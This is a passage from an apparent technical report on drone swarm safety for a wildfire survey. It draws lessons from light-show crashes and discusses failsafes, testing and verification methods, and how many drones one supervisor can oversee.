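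One drone hit a seven-year-old boy, who needed open-heart surgery. FOX 35 News' *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone had been flying for less than a minute. It climbed to about 42 metres, hovered briefly, then came down at up to 30 metres per second and crossed the geofence, the virtual boundary that triggers a failsafe. It was still moving at about 20 metres per second when it hit him.

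The pilot lost control of 43 drones but let the others finish the show, because he thought stopping and recovering them in mid-air would be more dangerous. They all landed without incident. That doesn't show he was right, since nobody knows what would have happened if he had stopped them.

### Sydney, May 2026

About 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay in Sydney around 19:30 on 25 May 2026. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on the ground or on structures, including a bridge. ATSB (2026) lists no injuries.

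The only detailed explanation so far comes from the operator, Skymagic. It said an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" made some drones' positions less accurate, which triggered their failsafe landings (Australian Aviation, *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*). The pilots then stopped the rest of the fleet in the air, checked that it was stable and sent it home, according to the fuller statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*. Skymagic later mentioned outside interference.

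Accounts also differ on how close the drones came to people. In Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay*, a harbour worker describes a drone falling within metres of people he was with, while the organisers say that, as far as they know, none landed outside the exclusion zone. The ATSB investigation is still open and is expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026.

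### What carries over to a survey

The drones in all three shows followed fixed paths and made few choices beyond their failsafes. The accidents therefore don't show how well drones choose a detour or divide up an area. Survey drones also have far more room, so one that drifts 5 metres off its track is unlikely to hit another.

However, survey drones share weather, satellite signals, a radio network and a settings file, and they also follow failsafes that somebody chose beforehand. Delegation can help them cope, because a drone that measures a dangerous wind can turn back within seconds, even if the supervisor never looks at the wind display.

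Delegation can also turn one loss into several. If a strong downdraught behind a ridge brings down one drone, its neighbours will move to cover the gap and may fly into the same downdraught. The fire service can limit the losses with a rule that once two drones have failed in the same place, no others may enter without the supervisor's approval.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many drones fail together because they depend on the same thing. Average losses don't show this risk. Suppose a show uses 500 drones, and each fails independently once in 1,000 flights. The operator loses 0.5 drones per show on average. Six shows in ten have no losses, and only about one in 6,000 has five or more.

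Now suppose the drones never fail individually, but one show in 1,000 has a shared fault that brings down 427 of them. The average loss is 0.43 drones per show, slightly lower than before. An operator who compared only the averages would choose this fleet, even though it would eventually lose 427 drones at once.

Pilots learn little from experience about shared faults like this, because a 500-drone show gives them 500 chances to see an individual fault but only one to see a shared fault. The Orlando pilot had worked about 300 shows. If a shared fault occurs in one show in 1,000, a pilot with that record has a 74 per cent chance of never having seen it. The Melbourne pilot had flown 32 training or operational shows, and the operator had never cancelled a show because of wind.

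Spare drones protect a survey against individual failures but not against bad weather. If each of the 20 survey drones fails independently once in 100 flights, two spares are enough for 99.9 per cent of flights, but a gale will ground the spares as well.

The same calculation can help set the threshold for an alarm. Three or more of the 20 drones would fail by chance in only about one flight in 1,000, so three with the same fault probably have a common cause. Minor warnings need a higher threshold if they are common on normal flights. In Melbourne, a drone reported being out of position when it was only 0.8 metres from its target, but 123 such reports before the swarm set off should have exceeded any threshold.

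When a drone had an autopilot error, the crew's emergency procedure required the pilot to order it to return and, if that failed, fly it back by hand. The pilot had never seen more than one of these errors at a time and now had ten, which the procedure didn't allow for.

### Choosing a failsafe

Each failsafe depends on some part of the drone still working, and on what is around and below it.

| Action | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
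|---|---|---|
| Hover | The link drops briefly | The wind is too strong, the position is wrong or the battery is low |
| Land on the spot | The battery or a motor is failing over empty ground | People, water or fire are below |
| Return | The link is lost but position and battery are good | There is a strong headwind, or many drones return at once |
| Climb | A ridge blocks the radio | The wind is stronger higher up, or crewed aircraft are near |
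| Continue | The link is lost but the plan is still sound | The path or position is wrong |
| Stop the motors | The drone is heading for people and nothing else works | Anyone is where it will fall |

Hovering seems cautious because the drone goes nowhere, but it may need full power in a strong wind. Returning has a similar weakness. The time it takes is

time home = distance ÷ (airspeed − headwind)

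A survey drone flying at 10 metres per second can cover 3 kilometres in still air on its five-minute reserve. Against a headwind of 6 metres per second, the same trip would take 12.5 minutes, so the drone would come down after 1.2 kilometres. A landing field 3 kilometres downwind would be a better choice, because the drone could reach it in just over three minutes. The fire service should therefore choose emergency landing fields on several sides of the area.

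Many geofences stop a drone's motors as a last resort. The Melbourne drones first tried to fly back inside the fence, then shut down their motors if they remained outside. A similar cut-off stopped one of 540 show drones in Durham, England, on 29 March 2025, after it miscalculated its height. AAIB (2025), a summary from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, attributes the error to vibration, possibly from a worn motor. The software calculated that the drone was descending and applied thrust, so the drone climbed to 196 metres. After the motors stopped, it landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the area kept clear of people.

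The horizontal distance a drone travels as it falls also depends on the wind. If a survey drone loses power at 110 metres while moving at 18 metres per second over the ground (10 from its own airspeed and 8 from the wind), it lands about 85 metres away, ignoring air resistance. In a wind of 12 metres per second, it lands 104 metres away, which is more than the margin around the village. The fire service should widen the margin as the wind rises.

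The wind that brought down the drones in Melbourne also made the exclusion zone too small. The pilot had left an estimated 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a public jetty, but the operator's rules required 70. The ATSB calculated that wind at twice the permitted speed would have required more than 100 metres.

A drone's landing site should depend on what is on the ground. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), by Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, argues that an autonomous aircraft has to identify possible landing sites, choose the least risky one and reach it despite its fault. The nearest site isn't always the safest. A damaged drone may not be able to compare sites well, so the fire service should mark suitable fields before take-off. It should exclude dry grass, where a damaged battery could start another fire, and any field that helicopters might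 use.

### Finding a position without satellites

A second satellite receiver is little protection against jamming, because the jammer blocks both. Backup positioning has to use something other than satellite signals, such as a downward-facing camera that matches the ground to a stored map. Over a fire, smoke may block the camera's view, and the drone then has to estimate its movement from its accelerometers and gyroscopes.

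That estimate soon becomes unreliable. A constant accelerometer error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. With an accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared, the estimate is wrong by 22 metres after half a minute and 90 metres after a minute. Near the village, the 90-metre error nearly uses up the 100-metre margin, so the drone should land within that minute unless it finds its position again.

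A drone doesn't always need to land when its position estimate becomes less accurate. Light-show drones flying 1.5 metres apart can't tolerate an error of several metres. If the error in the wildfire survey grows from 2 to 10 metres, two drones meeting head-on need 44 metres between them instead of 28, but most of the drones are already many times farther apart than that. They can keep flying with wider separation and a wider margin around the village. A supplier who reuses a light show's failsafe settings could make a survey swarm land unnecessarily.

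### When every drone follows its failsafe

Each Melbourne drone could return safely on its own, but the ATSB warns that ordering the whole swarm back would probably have caused many collisions because the drones had no obstacle sensors. The operator's general emergency procedure still listed a return order to all the drones as one way to get them down.

Other failsafes conflict too. If drones in stacked layers all land, any that descend faster can hit those below. If they all hover, they stay apart, but their batteries run low at about the same time and the supervisor has to bring them all down quickly.

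If all 20 survey drones return to one landing point that takes one drone a minute, the last would have to wait 19 minutes with only a five-minute reserve. The fire service can instead set up five well-separated landing points and assign four drones to each. Each point has four marked spots, so a drone that has landed doesn't block the next.

The drones also need a way to take turns landing without a link. Each can have one fixed minute in every four when it may land. For example, drone 1 can land in minutes 0, 4 and 8, and drone 2 in minutes 1, 5 and 9. Satellite signals set the drones' clocks before take-off, and the clocks stay accurate enough for the flight even if the signals disappear. Each drone can then follow its schedule without information about when or whether the others turned back.

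Each drone flies home at its own reserved height, 10 metres from the next drone's, and waits at that height to one side of the landing point until its turn to land. Drones that are close together when the fault occurs have to move apart sideways before changing height, and the safety filter described earlier still has to prevent collisions as they do so.

An orderly return can keep a drone waiting for up to four minutes, so the reserve has to grow from five minutes to nine. Each drone can then photograph at most 126 cells per flight instead of 150. These figures assume still air. A headwind reduces the number of cells further, so the fire service may have to survey a smaller area on a windy day.

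### Automatic stops before launch

The Melbourne drones hovered over the launch site for much of the time between take-off and 18:31:11, while the number of errors grew. Nothing in the launch sequence stopped them from setting off, so the pilot had to notice the problem, understand it and send the right command before the timer ran out. The operator has since added several points to the sequence where the crew must decide whether to continue.

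An automatic stop works the other way round, because the launch goes ahead only if every condition is met. For the wildfire survey, the software could require the following:

1. Every drone reports the same version of the area, limits, landing points and failsafes.
2. A second person has checked the area against landmarks on an independent map.
3. One drone has climbed to working height and measured the wind there for five minutes.
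4. The first four drones have hovered at 10 metres for a minute without showing the same fault.

Comparing the drones' files would catch mistakes like the one WDBO reports from Orlando, where a change to the show's centre reached only 498 of the 500 drones. It would not catch a wrong setting that every drone had received. For example, rotating the survey map by 7 degrees would move a village 5 kilometres from the centre by 610 metres, so all the drones would avoid the wrong place. A person could spot this by checking a landmark near the village, but not by only confirming that the file had loaded.

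Wind can change after the test drone lands, so every drone should keep estimating it from its own tilt and motor speed. The ground station should sound an alarm before the wind reaches the limit, and the software should stop further launches without waiting for the supervisor.

After any restart or change of settings, the crew should begin the checks again from the first one. In Orlando, the crew restarted the fleet within five minutes of the show. The pilot later said that "another 5–10 minutes" and one more run through the checklist might have changed the outcome, according to FOX 35 News. Sky Elements now requires two certified pilots, signed checklists and locked flight settings. The fire service could also have the software cancel the launch if the checks aren't finished by a set time, so that nobody has to argue for a delay while others wait.

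### Failsafes for the wildfire survey

Survey drones normally lose the link behind ridges, so a drone should not return home as soon as this happens. But its permission to make detours ends as soon as a crewed aircraft enters the area, and a drone out of contact can't be alerted. After a minute without contact, it should therefore descend to 60 metres, the bottom of its permitted range, and start no new detours. After ten minutes, it should return home.

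Climbing might restore the link sooner, but it could also put the drone in the path of a helicopter it has no information about. The fire service might therefore allow a climb only if the air commander has confirmed before take-off that no crewed aircraft will enter the valley during the flight.

The table gives one possible set of rules. A drone's own response can't depend on how many other drones have the same fault, because it may be unable to contact them.

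| Fault | What the drone does by itself | What changes if three or more report it |
|---|---|---|
| Link lost | Finishes work in its own sector at 60 metres, returns after ten minutes | The supervisor warns the air commander and sends no replacements |
| Satellite position lost | Uses its camera; lands within a minute if that fails | The supervisor stops launches and checks for interference |
| Wind above the limit | Flies to the nearest field it can reach in that wind | The supervisor recalls the others while they can still get back |
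| Low battery | Returns at its reserved height and lands in its turn | The supervisor checks whether wind is draining the batteries |
| Settings differ from the approved version | Refuses to take off; in flight, pauses the survey and asks the supervisor | The supervisor suspends the survey |

Some combinations of failures still need a decision in advance. If a drone loses both its link and its position over a fire crew, it can't land on the spot or find a field. The least bad option may be to fly away from the crew on its last known heading for 20 seconds and then land. An accelerometer error of 0.05 metres per second squared would put its position estimate about 10 metres off by then, on top of any initial error. The fire service should work out where that would take the drone before allowing flights over crews.

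The supervisor's emergency stop should go to every drone unless the supervisor deliberately selects fewer. This would prevent a repeat of Melbourne, where the first order went to no drones. The screen should then show how many drones have received the order and how many have stopped moving. A drone that has accepted the order to hold but is losing height should trigger an alarm, because the supervisor may still have time to send it downwind to a landing field.

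## Testing whether a swarm's behaviour can be predicted

To recognise when to stop the drones, a supervisor needs a good idea of what they should be doing. In a light show every drone has a timed path, so any departure from it is a fault. Nobody can predict each drone's path in the wildfire survey, because it depends on where the drones find heat, which messages get through and how the wind blows.

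The fire service can still predict the swarm's general behaviour as a range. For example, it might expect the swarm to photograph between 88 and 96 per cent of the assigned cells on 19 flights out of 20. It can also predict that the drones will keep within limits, such as staying at least 8 metres apart, without predicting where they will go. Many trial runs can support a predicted range, but they can't show that the drones will keep within a limit on every flight.

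### Why testing one drone is not enough

Suppose a drone is always in one of five modes: surveying, making a detour, avoiding another aircraft, returning or landing. One drone has five states to test, but 20 drones have 5²⁰ joint states, or about 95 trillion. A computer that checked a million of them per second would take three years. If the drones are interchangeable, testers need only count how many are in each mode, which leaves 10,626 combinations. But the count doesn't show whether three drones on detours are kilometres apart or over the same fire.

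A group can also change its behaviour abruptly when its surroundings change slightly. The standard example comes from physics. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, simulated particles that all move at the same speed. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all the particles within a fixed radius, including itself, and adds a random error. The measure of order is

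order = |sum of all velocities| ÷ (number of particles × speed)

It is 1 if all the particles move the same way and close to 0 if their directions are random. If eight drones fly east and two fly west, it is 0.6.

In two of the simulations, 300 particles made random errors of up to 3 degrees. When they were spread thinly, with about 1.5 particles in each circle of that radius, they formed separate groups heading in different directions. With about 38 in each circle, they all moved in the same direction. Raising the error also destroyed this order, even though the particles followed the same rule throughout.

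Late information can have the same effect. Pakpour and Vicsek (2023), in *Delays-induced Phase Transitions in Active Matter*, added a reaction delay and a rule that pushes close particles apart. In one set of simulations, the particles moved together when the average delay was 5 steps, but in complete disorder when it was 15. A particle that reacts late is already very close to its neighbour, so it turns away sharply, often towards another particle.

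In *Order-Disorder Transition and Phase Separation in Delay Vicsek Model*, Horton and Holubec (2025) left out the push and found that short delays made the ordered state more stable, while long ones made it less stable. Engineers therefore can't rely on a general rule about delays and have to test the actual design.

These models contain thousands of particles, and survey drones don't need to fly in the same direction. The closest equivalent in the survey is a jam, in which drones that converge on one fire spend their time avoiding one another instead of photographing it.

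### Checking every state of a model

In model checking, a program explores every state the drones could reach under a simplified description of their rules. If it finds a forbidden state, it lists the steps that led there.

The fire service's rules allow no more than three drones off their tracks at once. Suppose two are already off their tracks when drones A and B detect heat within the same second. Each counts two others, concludes there is room for one more, and leaves. Four drones are now off their tracks, although each followed the rule. A model checker would find this fault if the model allowed messages to arrive late. The designer could fix it by creating three numbered permits and requiring a drone to hold one while off its track. If a drone crashes while holding a permit, the swarm can make fewer detours but still can't exceed the limit.

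The number of states limits this method. In the 2013 paper *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, an ordinary model checker failed to finish building a model of 90 robots within an hour. The paper's own method checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds and proved that the result held for any number. Such a proof has to show that any failure possible in a larger group is also possible in the small one. Without it, checking a small group can miss failures. For example, a check of the detour rule with three drones would find no problem, because it takes four to break the limit.

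Some questions about groups of any size have no general method for answering them. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) proves that this is true of whether simple robots are safe when they move around a ring, each at its own pace. If the robots move in step, a program can always decide whether they are safe. A program can also decide this for robots that move at their own pace if their rules belong to a certain class, so a designer may be able to choose rules that a program can check.

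Model checkers also leave out a lot of physics. According to *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022), earlier researchers could check models close to the real control software only for groups of fewer than four robots. Methods that handle larger groups ignore physical motion, even though it may cause the unexpected behaviour. For example, wind could push a fourth drone off its track even if a proof shows that no more than three drones hold permits.

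### Simulations and searches for failures

A simulation can include wind, braking and lost messages, but it covers only the cases that someone runs. Testers can run random cases to estimate how often a failure happens. They can also search for failures by taking the runs that came closest to one, such as those in which two drones nearly touched, and varying them until something goes wrong. This search finds rare faults sooner than random runs do, but it can't show how rare they are.

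*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes a search for failures caused by giving one simulated drone a false position. In one failure, that drone moved away, a neighbour got stuck trying to stay with it, and a third drone hit the neighbour. Testing only the drone with the false position would not have revealed the danger, because that drone was not in the collision.

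Faulty drones that keep flying deserve particular attention. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a review of the field, cites Winfield and Nembrini's finding that a robot's partial failure caused a swarm more trouble than its total failure. For example, a survey drone with a broken receiver can skew its neighbours' estimates of wind speed, whereas one that crashes leaves a gap.

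Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared several methods of testing one swarm. Five ground robots searched a 3.7-metre square room for three coat carriers, and a safety rule barred them from the area in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, and used data from the simulations to build models for a model checker. All the methods showed that the robots broke the rule. The robots moved at random and avoided only obstacles, so each could work as designed and still block the exit.

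The model checker relied on data from the simulations, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The five real trials were the only independent check. They confirmed the flaw but showed that the detailed simulation had understated it. In trials of 200 seconds, a robot was in front of the exit for 73 seconds on average, compared with 46 in the simulation. More than one robot was in the surrounding buffer zone for 44 seconds, compared with 11. In the simple simulation, robots also avoided obstacles more often than they worked, which the researchers warned could stop the robots making progress.

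### Testing the real software and hardware

In a software-in-the-loop test, the real autopilot code flies a simulated aircraft on an ordinary computer. A hardware-in-the-loop test uses the drone's own computer and feeds it simulated sensor readings, which can reveal slow processors and faulty connections. A digital twin is a detailed simulation of a particular system.

Borghoff and colleagues built a digital twin of their coastal swarm that ran the real autopilot code. With it they found the duplicate orders that made two drones collide, and also a flaw in the safety check. Each vehicle had a safety program that could veto dangerous commands, but the veto worked only if the control program it supervised applied it. When the researchers made the control program ignore vetoes, the drone hit a building at about 5 metres per second in all ten runs. When they put a separate gate between the control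 program and the autopilot, the drone stopped about 6 metres from the building every time. The safety limits were the same in both setups, so an engineer who reviewed only the limits would have missed the flaw.

Another test froze the safety program's clock at a plausible time. When the sensors stopped updating, their last readings never appeared out of date, and the program kept using them.

Ten runs without a collision are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 28 per cent. The twin ran everything on one computer, so it couldn't show whether the safety check would survive an attack on the whole machine. The simulator generated the sensor readings, so the tests didn't show how well real sensors would detect an intruder.

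Testers can find the source of a problem by replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) does this in six levels for a drone that searches farm fields. The levels gradually add real object positions, prior maps, camera observations and flight control. If a fire detector performs worse when real images replace simulated ones, the fire service can look for the cause in the images before paying for flights.

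### How far flights differ from simulations

Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, measured the gap for a whole group. They flew ten drones outdoors near Bordeaux, with each drone adjusting its course to two neighbours. A setting called the alignment gain controlled how strongly each drone matched its neighbours' direction.

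In simulation, the group was on the boundary between disorder and order at gains of 0.05 to 0.075, and order stopped increasing at 0.1. In flight, the boundary was higher, at 0.1 to 0.2. An engineer who chose 0.1 from the simulation would have flown the drones at the boundary, where small disturbances have large effects. Verdoucq and colleagues attribute the shift mainly to their simplified model of how a drone moves, and the extra variation in flight to wind and to late or lost messages. They made few flights, so the exact boundary is uncertain. In a further simulation, 20 drones needed about twice the gain that ten drones needed to reach the same level of order.

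Simulations of single drones also differ from real flights, but engineers can reduce the error by measuring the aircraft. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) compares 50 simulated and 50 real flights through a 20-centimetre opening. The simulation underestimated the drone's typical maximum tilt by 42 per cent and its rotation speed by 15 per cent. After the researchers entered the real drone's mass and motor response, the errors fell to 4 and 6 per cent. *Crazyflow* (2026) reports that its simulator's average distance between simulated and real positions, for one popular small drone, is at least 46 per cent smaller than that of widely used simulators.

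*FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports no significant difference between simulation and reality for nine manoeuvres, each flown 20 times in both. Its conclusion that overall performance was statistically equivalent is too strong, because a small test can easily miss a real difference. The comparison also covered a single drone's success rate, not how several drones affect one another.

A fire service can therefore use simulation to find faults and compare designs before it has an aircraft. It should be wary of any exact threshold from a simulation until flights confirm it.

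### What flight tests can establish

Flights with one drone show how it brakes, how far it drifts and whether its failsafes work, but not how drones affect one another. A swarm needs new tests each time its size increases, because ten drones form 45 pairs that could come into conflict, while 100 form 4,950, and the extra drones may also fill up the radio channel.

The number of flights needed soon becomes impractical. Supporting a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights fail, at 95 per cent confidence, takes about 3,000 independent flights without a failure, by the same calculation as for the discarded images. At ten flights a day, that is 300 days. One failure would raise the number to about 4,700.

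The flights also have to be independent. If 20 drones fly together 150 times, the fire service has 3,000 drone flights but only 150 tests for shared faults, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent. Even 3,000 flights in calm air are poor evidence of how the drones will perform in wind.

A software update may invalidate earlier test results, depending on what it can affect. For example, a new fire detector doesn't change how hard a drone brakes, so the braking tests are still valid. But it changes where the drones go and how often they meet, so the test flights with several drones may no longer be representative.

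Simulated flights can't make up for a shortage of real ones. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) uses simulated flights for its statistics and treats each real flight as a demonstration that something is feasible. A fire service that added 2,900 simulated flights to 100 real ones would be assuming that the simulator is accurate, which is one of the things the real flights are supposed to test.

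### Building an assurance case

Since no single method is enough, engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that links each safety claim to the tests or proofs that support it. Reviewers can then see which claims have weak evidence.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) sets out a way to build one for emergent behaviour, because existing robot standards cover individual robots and not what a group does. It has six stages:

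1. Define the swarm's task, surroundings and dangers.
2. Write safety requirements for the whole group.
3. Decide what data and test conditions are needed.
4. Design the individual rules and test the behaviour they produce.
5. Verify that behaviour against the requirements.
6. Put the software on real robots and test it again.

The team adds the evidence from each stage to the argument, and may return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem. In the last stage, the team also records how it expects real behaviour to differ from behaviour in the tests.

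The second stage matters most for a swarm because some of a swarm's requirements cannot be tested on one robot. One such requirement for the coat-carrying robots is that fewer than 10 per cent may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time. A similar requirement for the wildfire survey might be that no more than two drones circle or wait at once during normal work.

Some of the example requirements are impractical. One requires that serious collisions increase by less than 0.1 per cent when a tenth of the robots lose communication. If there is normally less than one such collision a day, that means less than one extra collision in 1,000 days, an increase too small for any affordable trial to detect. Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet worked through the whole process for a single swarm, and suggest fire monitoring as a future case.

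### Can anyone certify a learned controller?

Critics argue that nobody can certify a controller that has learned its behaviour. Engineers can't work out what a neural network will do by reading its millions of numbers, and tests cover only a tiny share of the situations it may meet. Retraining can also change its behaviour in situations that nobody retests. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) calls the gap between simulation and flight a primary cause of failure in learned controllers, partly because simulators often assume that motors respond immediately, while those of very small drones take about 0.15 seconds.

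The usual reply is that engineers don't have to certify the learned part if a simple, checked safety filter can override it. Borghoff and colleagues note that an older design called Simplex is based on this idea, and that an industry standard, ASTM F3269, brought it into drone practice. Their test with the building supports it, since the gate stopped the drone even though the control program was steering it into the building. The test also shows that the filter has to be placed where the controller can't bypass it.

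The reply works for limits that the filter can measure, such as distance, height and the village boundary, but not for the quality of the survey. If a learned planner steers every drone away from smoke, it breaks no limit, so the filter never intervenes, but the swarm may miss the fires underneath. The fire service still has to run trials to support its claims about coverage and missed fires, and repeat the trials after retraining. Whether a regulator accepts the filter as sufficient is a separate question.

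### A test plan for the wildfire survey

Before each stage of flying, the fire service should write down what it expects, including the share of cells covered, the closest approach between drones and the time needed to land them all. Otherwise it could easily explain away a surprising result. The plan below uses invented figures.

| Stage | What to test | Continue if | Go back if |
|---|---|---|---|
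| Rules | Detour permits, claims on cells and landing turns, with late, lost and repeated messages | The checker finds no forbidden state, and a proof extends the result to 20 drones | It finds one |
| Simulation | 10,000 random flights with 10 to 30 drones, then a search for failures | Every drone keeps the hard limits | Any drone breaks one |
| Bench | Real computers and radios with frozen clocks, broken receivers and forged commands | The filter blocks every unsafe command | One reaches the motors |
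| 1 drone | Braking and drift with a full payload in the strongest permitted wind | The corrected simulation predicts new flights to within 10 per cent | The drone brakes less than the filter assumes |
| 4 drones, then 10 | Several drones sent to one heat source, lost links, group landings | At most 3 of 20 flights at each size fall outside the predicted range | Four or more do |
| 20 drones | Full surveys over empty ground | 60 flights pass without a serious fault | Any serious fault occurs |

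If the simulation is accurate and its predicted range should contain 95 per cent of flights, the chance that four or more of 20 flights fall outside that range is less than 2 per cent. If that many do, the simulation is probably wrong, and the fire service should correct it before adding drones.

In the simulation stage, the testers should also look for sudden changes in behaviour. They can send more and more drones to one fire, and delay their messages further each time, until the drones jam. If they jam at nine drones, the limit of three detours leaves a threefold margin. If they jam at four, the margin is too small, because the boundary in Verdoucq and colleagues' flights was at least twice as high as in their simulation.

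During any flight, the supervisor should stop the test if:

- two drones come within 8 metres of each other,
- a drone crosses a hard limit,
- three drones report the same fault, or
- a drone doesn't respond to an order within five seconds while its link is working.

Sixty surveys without a serious fault would be evidence that fewer than about 5 per cent of surveys have one. That rate may be acceptable over an empty hillside, but it is too high beside the village, so the first real surveys should be well away from houses.

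After a stop, the testers should try to reproduce the event in the simulation before anyone flies again. If they can't, the simulation is missing something, and they should recheck the results that let the drones reach that stage.

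## Supervising many drones at once

The test plan for the wildfire survey relies on a supervisor to stop the drones if, for example, three of them report the same fault. The supervisor has to notice the reports, work out what they mean and send an order while answering requests from 20 drones. How many drones one person can supervise depends on how long each can operate without help and how much attention it needs when it can't.

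### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of drones one person can supervise adequately. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a formula that amounts to

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to understand the robot's situation and instruct it. If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and each interaction takes 15, the supervisor can attend to four other drones before the first needs help again, so the fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, is five. For a fan-out of 20 with the same interaction time, each drone would have to work alone for 285 seconds.

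More autonomy doesn't always raise the fan-out. If better software doubles the neglect time to 120 seconds but also doubles the time needed to instruct each robot to 30 seconds, the fan-out is still five. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it may then get less done. A supervisor who distrusts the robots shortens the neglect time by stepping in early.

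Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing. If it rises from 15 seconds to 25, the fan-out drops from 5 to 3.4. A fire service that times its supervisor with one drone will therefore overestimate how many that person can handle.

Measuring fan-out directly is safer. Testers can add drones until the results stop improving, or give the supervisor too many and count how many are working properly at any moment. *Fan-out* then uses the formula in reverse to calculate interaction time from the measured fan-out, because interaction time is hard to observe when much of it is spent thinking.

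### When alarms arrive together

The formula assumes that the drones need attention one after another. Suppose instead that requests arrive independently at random and take 15 seconds each. If they keep the supervisor busy half the time, a request waits 7.5 seconds on average. At 80 per cent the average wait is 30 seconds, and at 95 per cent it is more than two minutes. The survey drones give up on a detour request after 60 seconds, so at 95 per cent many of these requests would expire unread. For requests to take up no more than half the supervisor's time, the 20 drones could send at most 120 an hour in total, or one every ten minutes each.

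When drones share a fault, their errors appear close together. In the Melbourne light show accident, according to the ATSB, 45 drones showed errors 15 seconds after the first drones took off. Handling them one by one, at 15 seconds each, would have taken more than 11 minutes, longer than the planned ten-minute show. The swarm set off for the show area about half a minute after the errors appeared, so the pilot would have had time to deal with only two drones. The pilot needed to treat the 45 errors as one problem and give one order.

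### One person and a hundred robots

The best evidence for much higher ratios comes from OFFSET, the DARPA programme described earlier. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) covers 12 shifts by the two people who took turns commanding the Raytheon-led team's swarm in the final experiment. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real air and ground vehicles (though the breakdown of the 93 adds up to only 86) and 30 to 125 simulated ones. The commanders wore virtual-reality headsets and sent the vehicles to search buildings, find hostile targets and disable them.

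Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and software converted the readings into a workload score. The software classed 3.2 per cent of 12,181 scores as overload, which at one score every five seconds is about half an hour in 17 hours. But the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. This could have hidden some of the overload, because the task depends heavily on watching a display.

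Technical faults strained the commanders more than the number of vehicles did. The longest overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds. It happened during problems with the mobile network and control software, when the team had restarted with only 30 simulated vehicles. Later in the same shift, the same commander was running more than 100 simulated vehicles and mostly stayed within the normal range. The other commander reported feeling "red lined" when the software that assigned vehicles could not be trusted to keep real and simulated drones apart. That commander then had to pick drones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety crew.

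Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!" That is fair for these two people, who had both helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. Other team members watched for hazards in the field, changed batteries and ran the computer that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes an OFFSET team with five roles, including a "swarm health engineer", and a commander who plans the mission but doesn't command the swarm directly. A ratio of 100 robots to one person therefore leaves out most of the people involved.

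Sharing the work between supervisors may help. In the shift with the most real vehicles set out for launch, 140, the two commanders divided the site between them. The researchers recorded the workload of one of them, and that commander's average was lower than in any other shift at the site. One shift is weak evidence, but a fire service could try splitting the survey area between two supervisors when the fire grows.

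The number of drones in the air also changes as they launch and land. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) addresses this variation. A fire service should test its effect on supervisors too, because someone who copes with a steady 20 drones may struggle when the number jumps from five to 20.

Too little work is also a problem. Attention to rare events tends to fade during a long, quiet watch (the vigilance decrement), and people come to accept what reliable software suggests or to assume nothing is wrong when it raises no alarm (automation bias). A supervisor who has seen hundreds of slopes correctly marked "no fire" is poorly prepared to notice one that is marked wrongly. The fire service can test for this by occasionally showing supervisors a picture of a known fire without an alarm, and can change supervisors more often if they start to miss these fires.

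### When to leave a swarm alone

A supervisor can also do harm by intervening too soon. When drones adjust to one another, they take time to settle after an order, and a second order can restart the process. Suppose the drones' headings differ by 30 degrees just after an order to turn north, and the difference halves every 10 seconds as they average their headings with their neighbours'. After 40 seconds, the difference is about 2 degrees. If the supervisor sends a correction every 10 seconds, and each one brings the difference back to 30 degrees, it never falls below 15.

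*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) calls the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". In the experiment, 21 people each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm did badly. Each person did the task three times: without delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

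| Condition | Average number of orders | How well connected the swarm was | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with predictions | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

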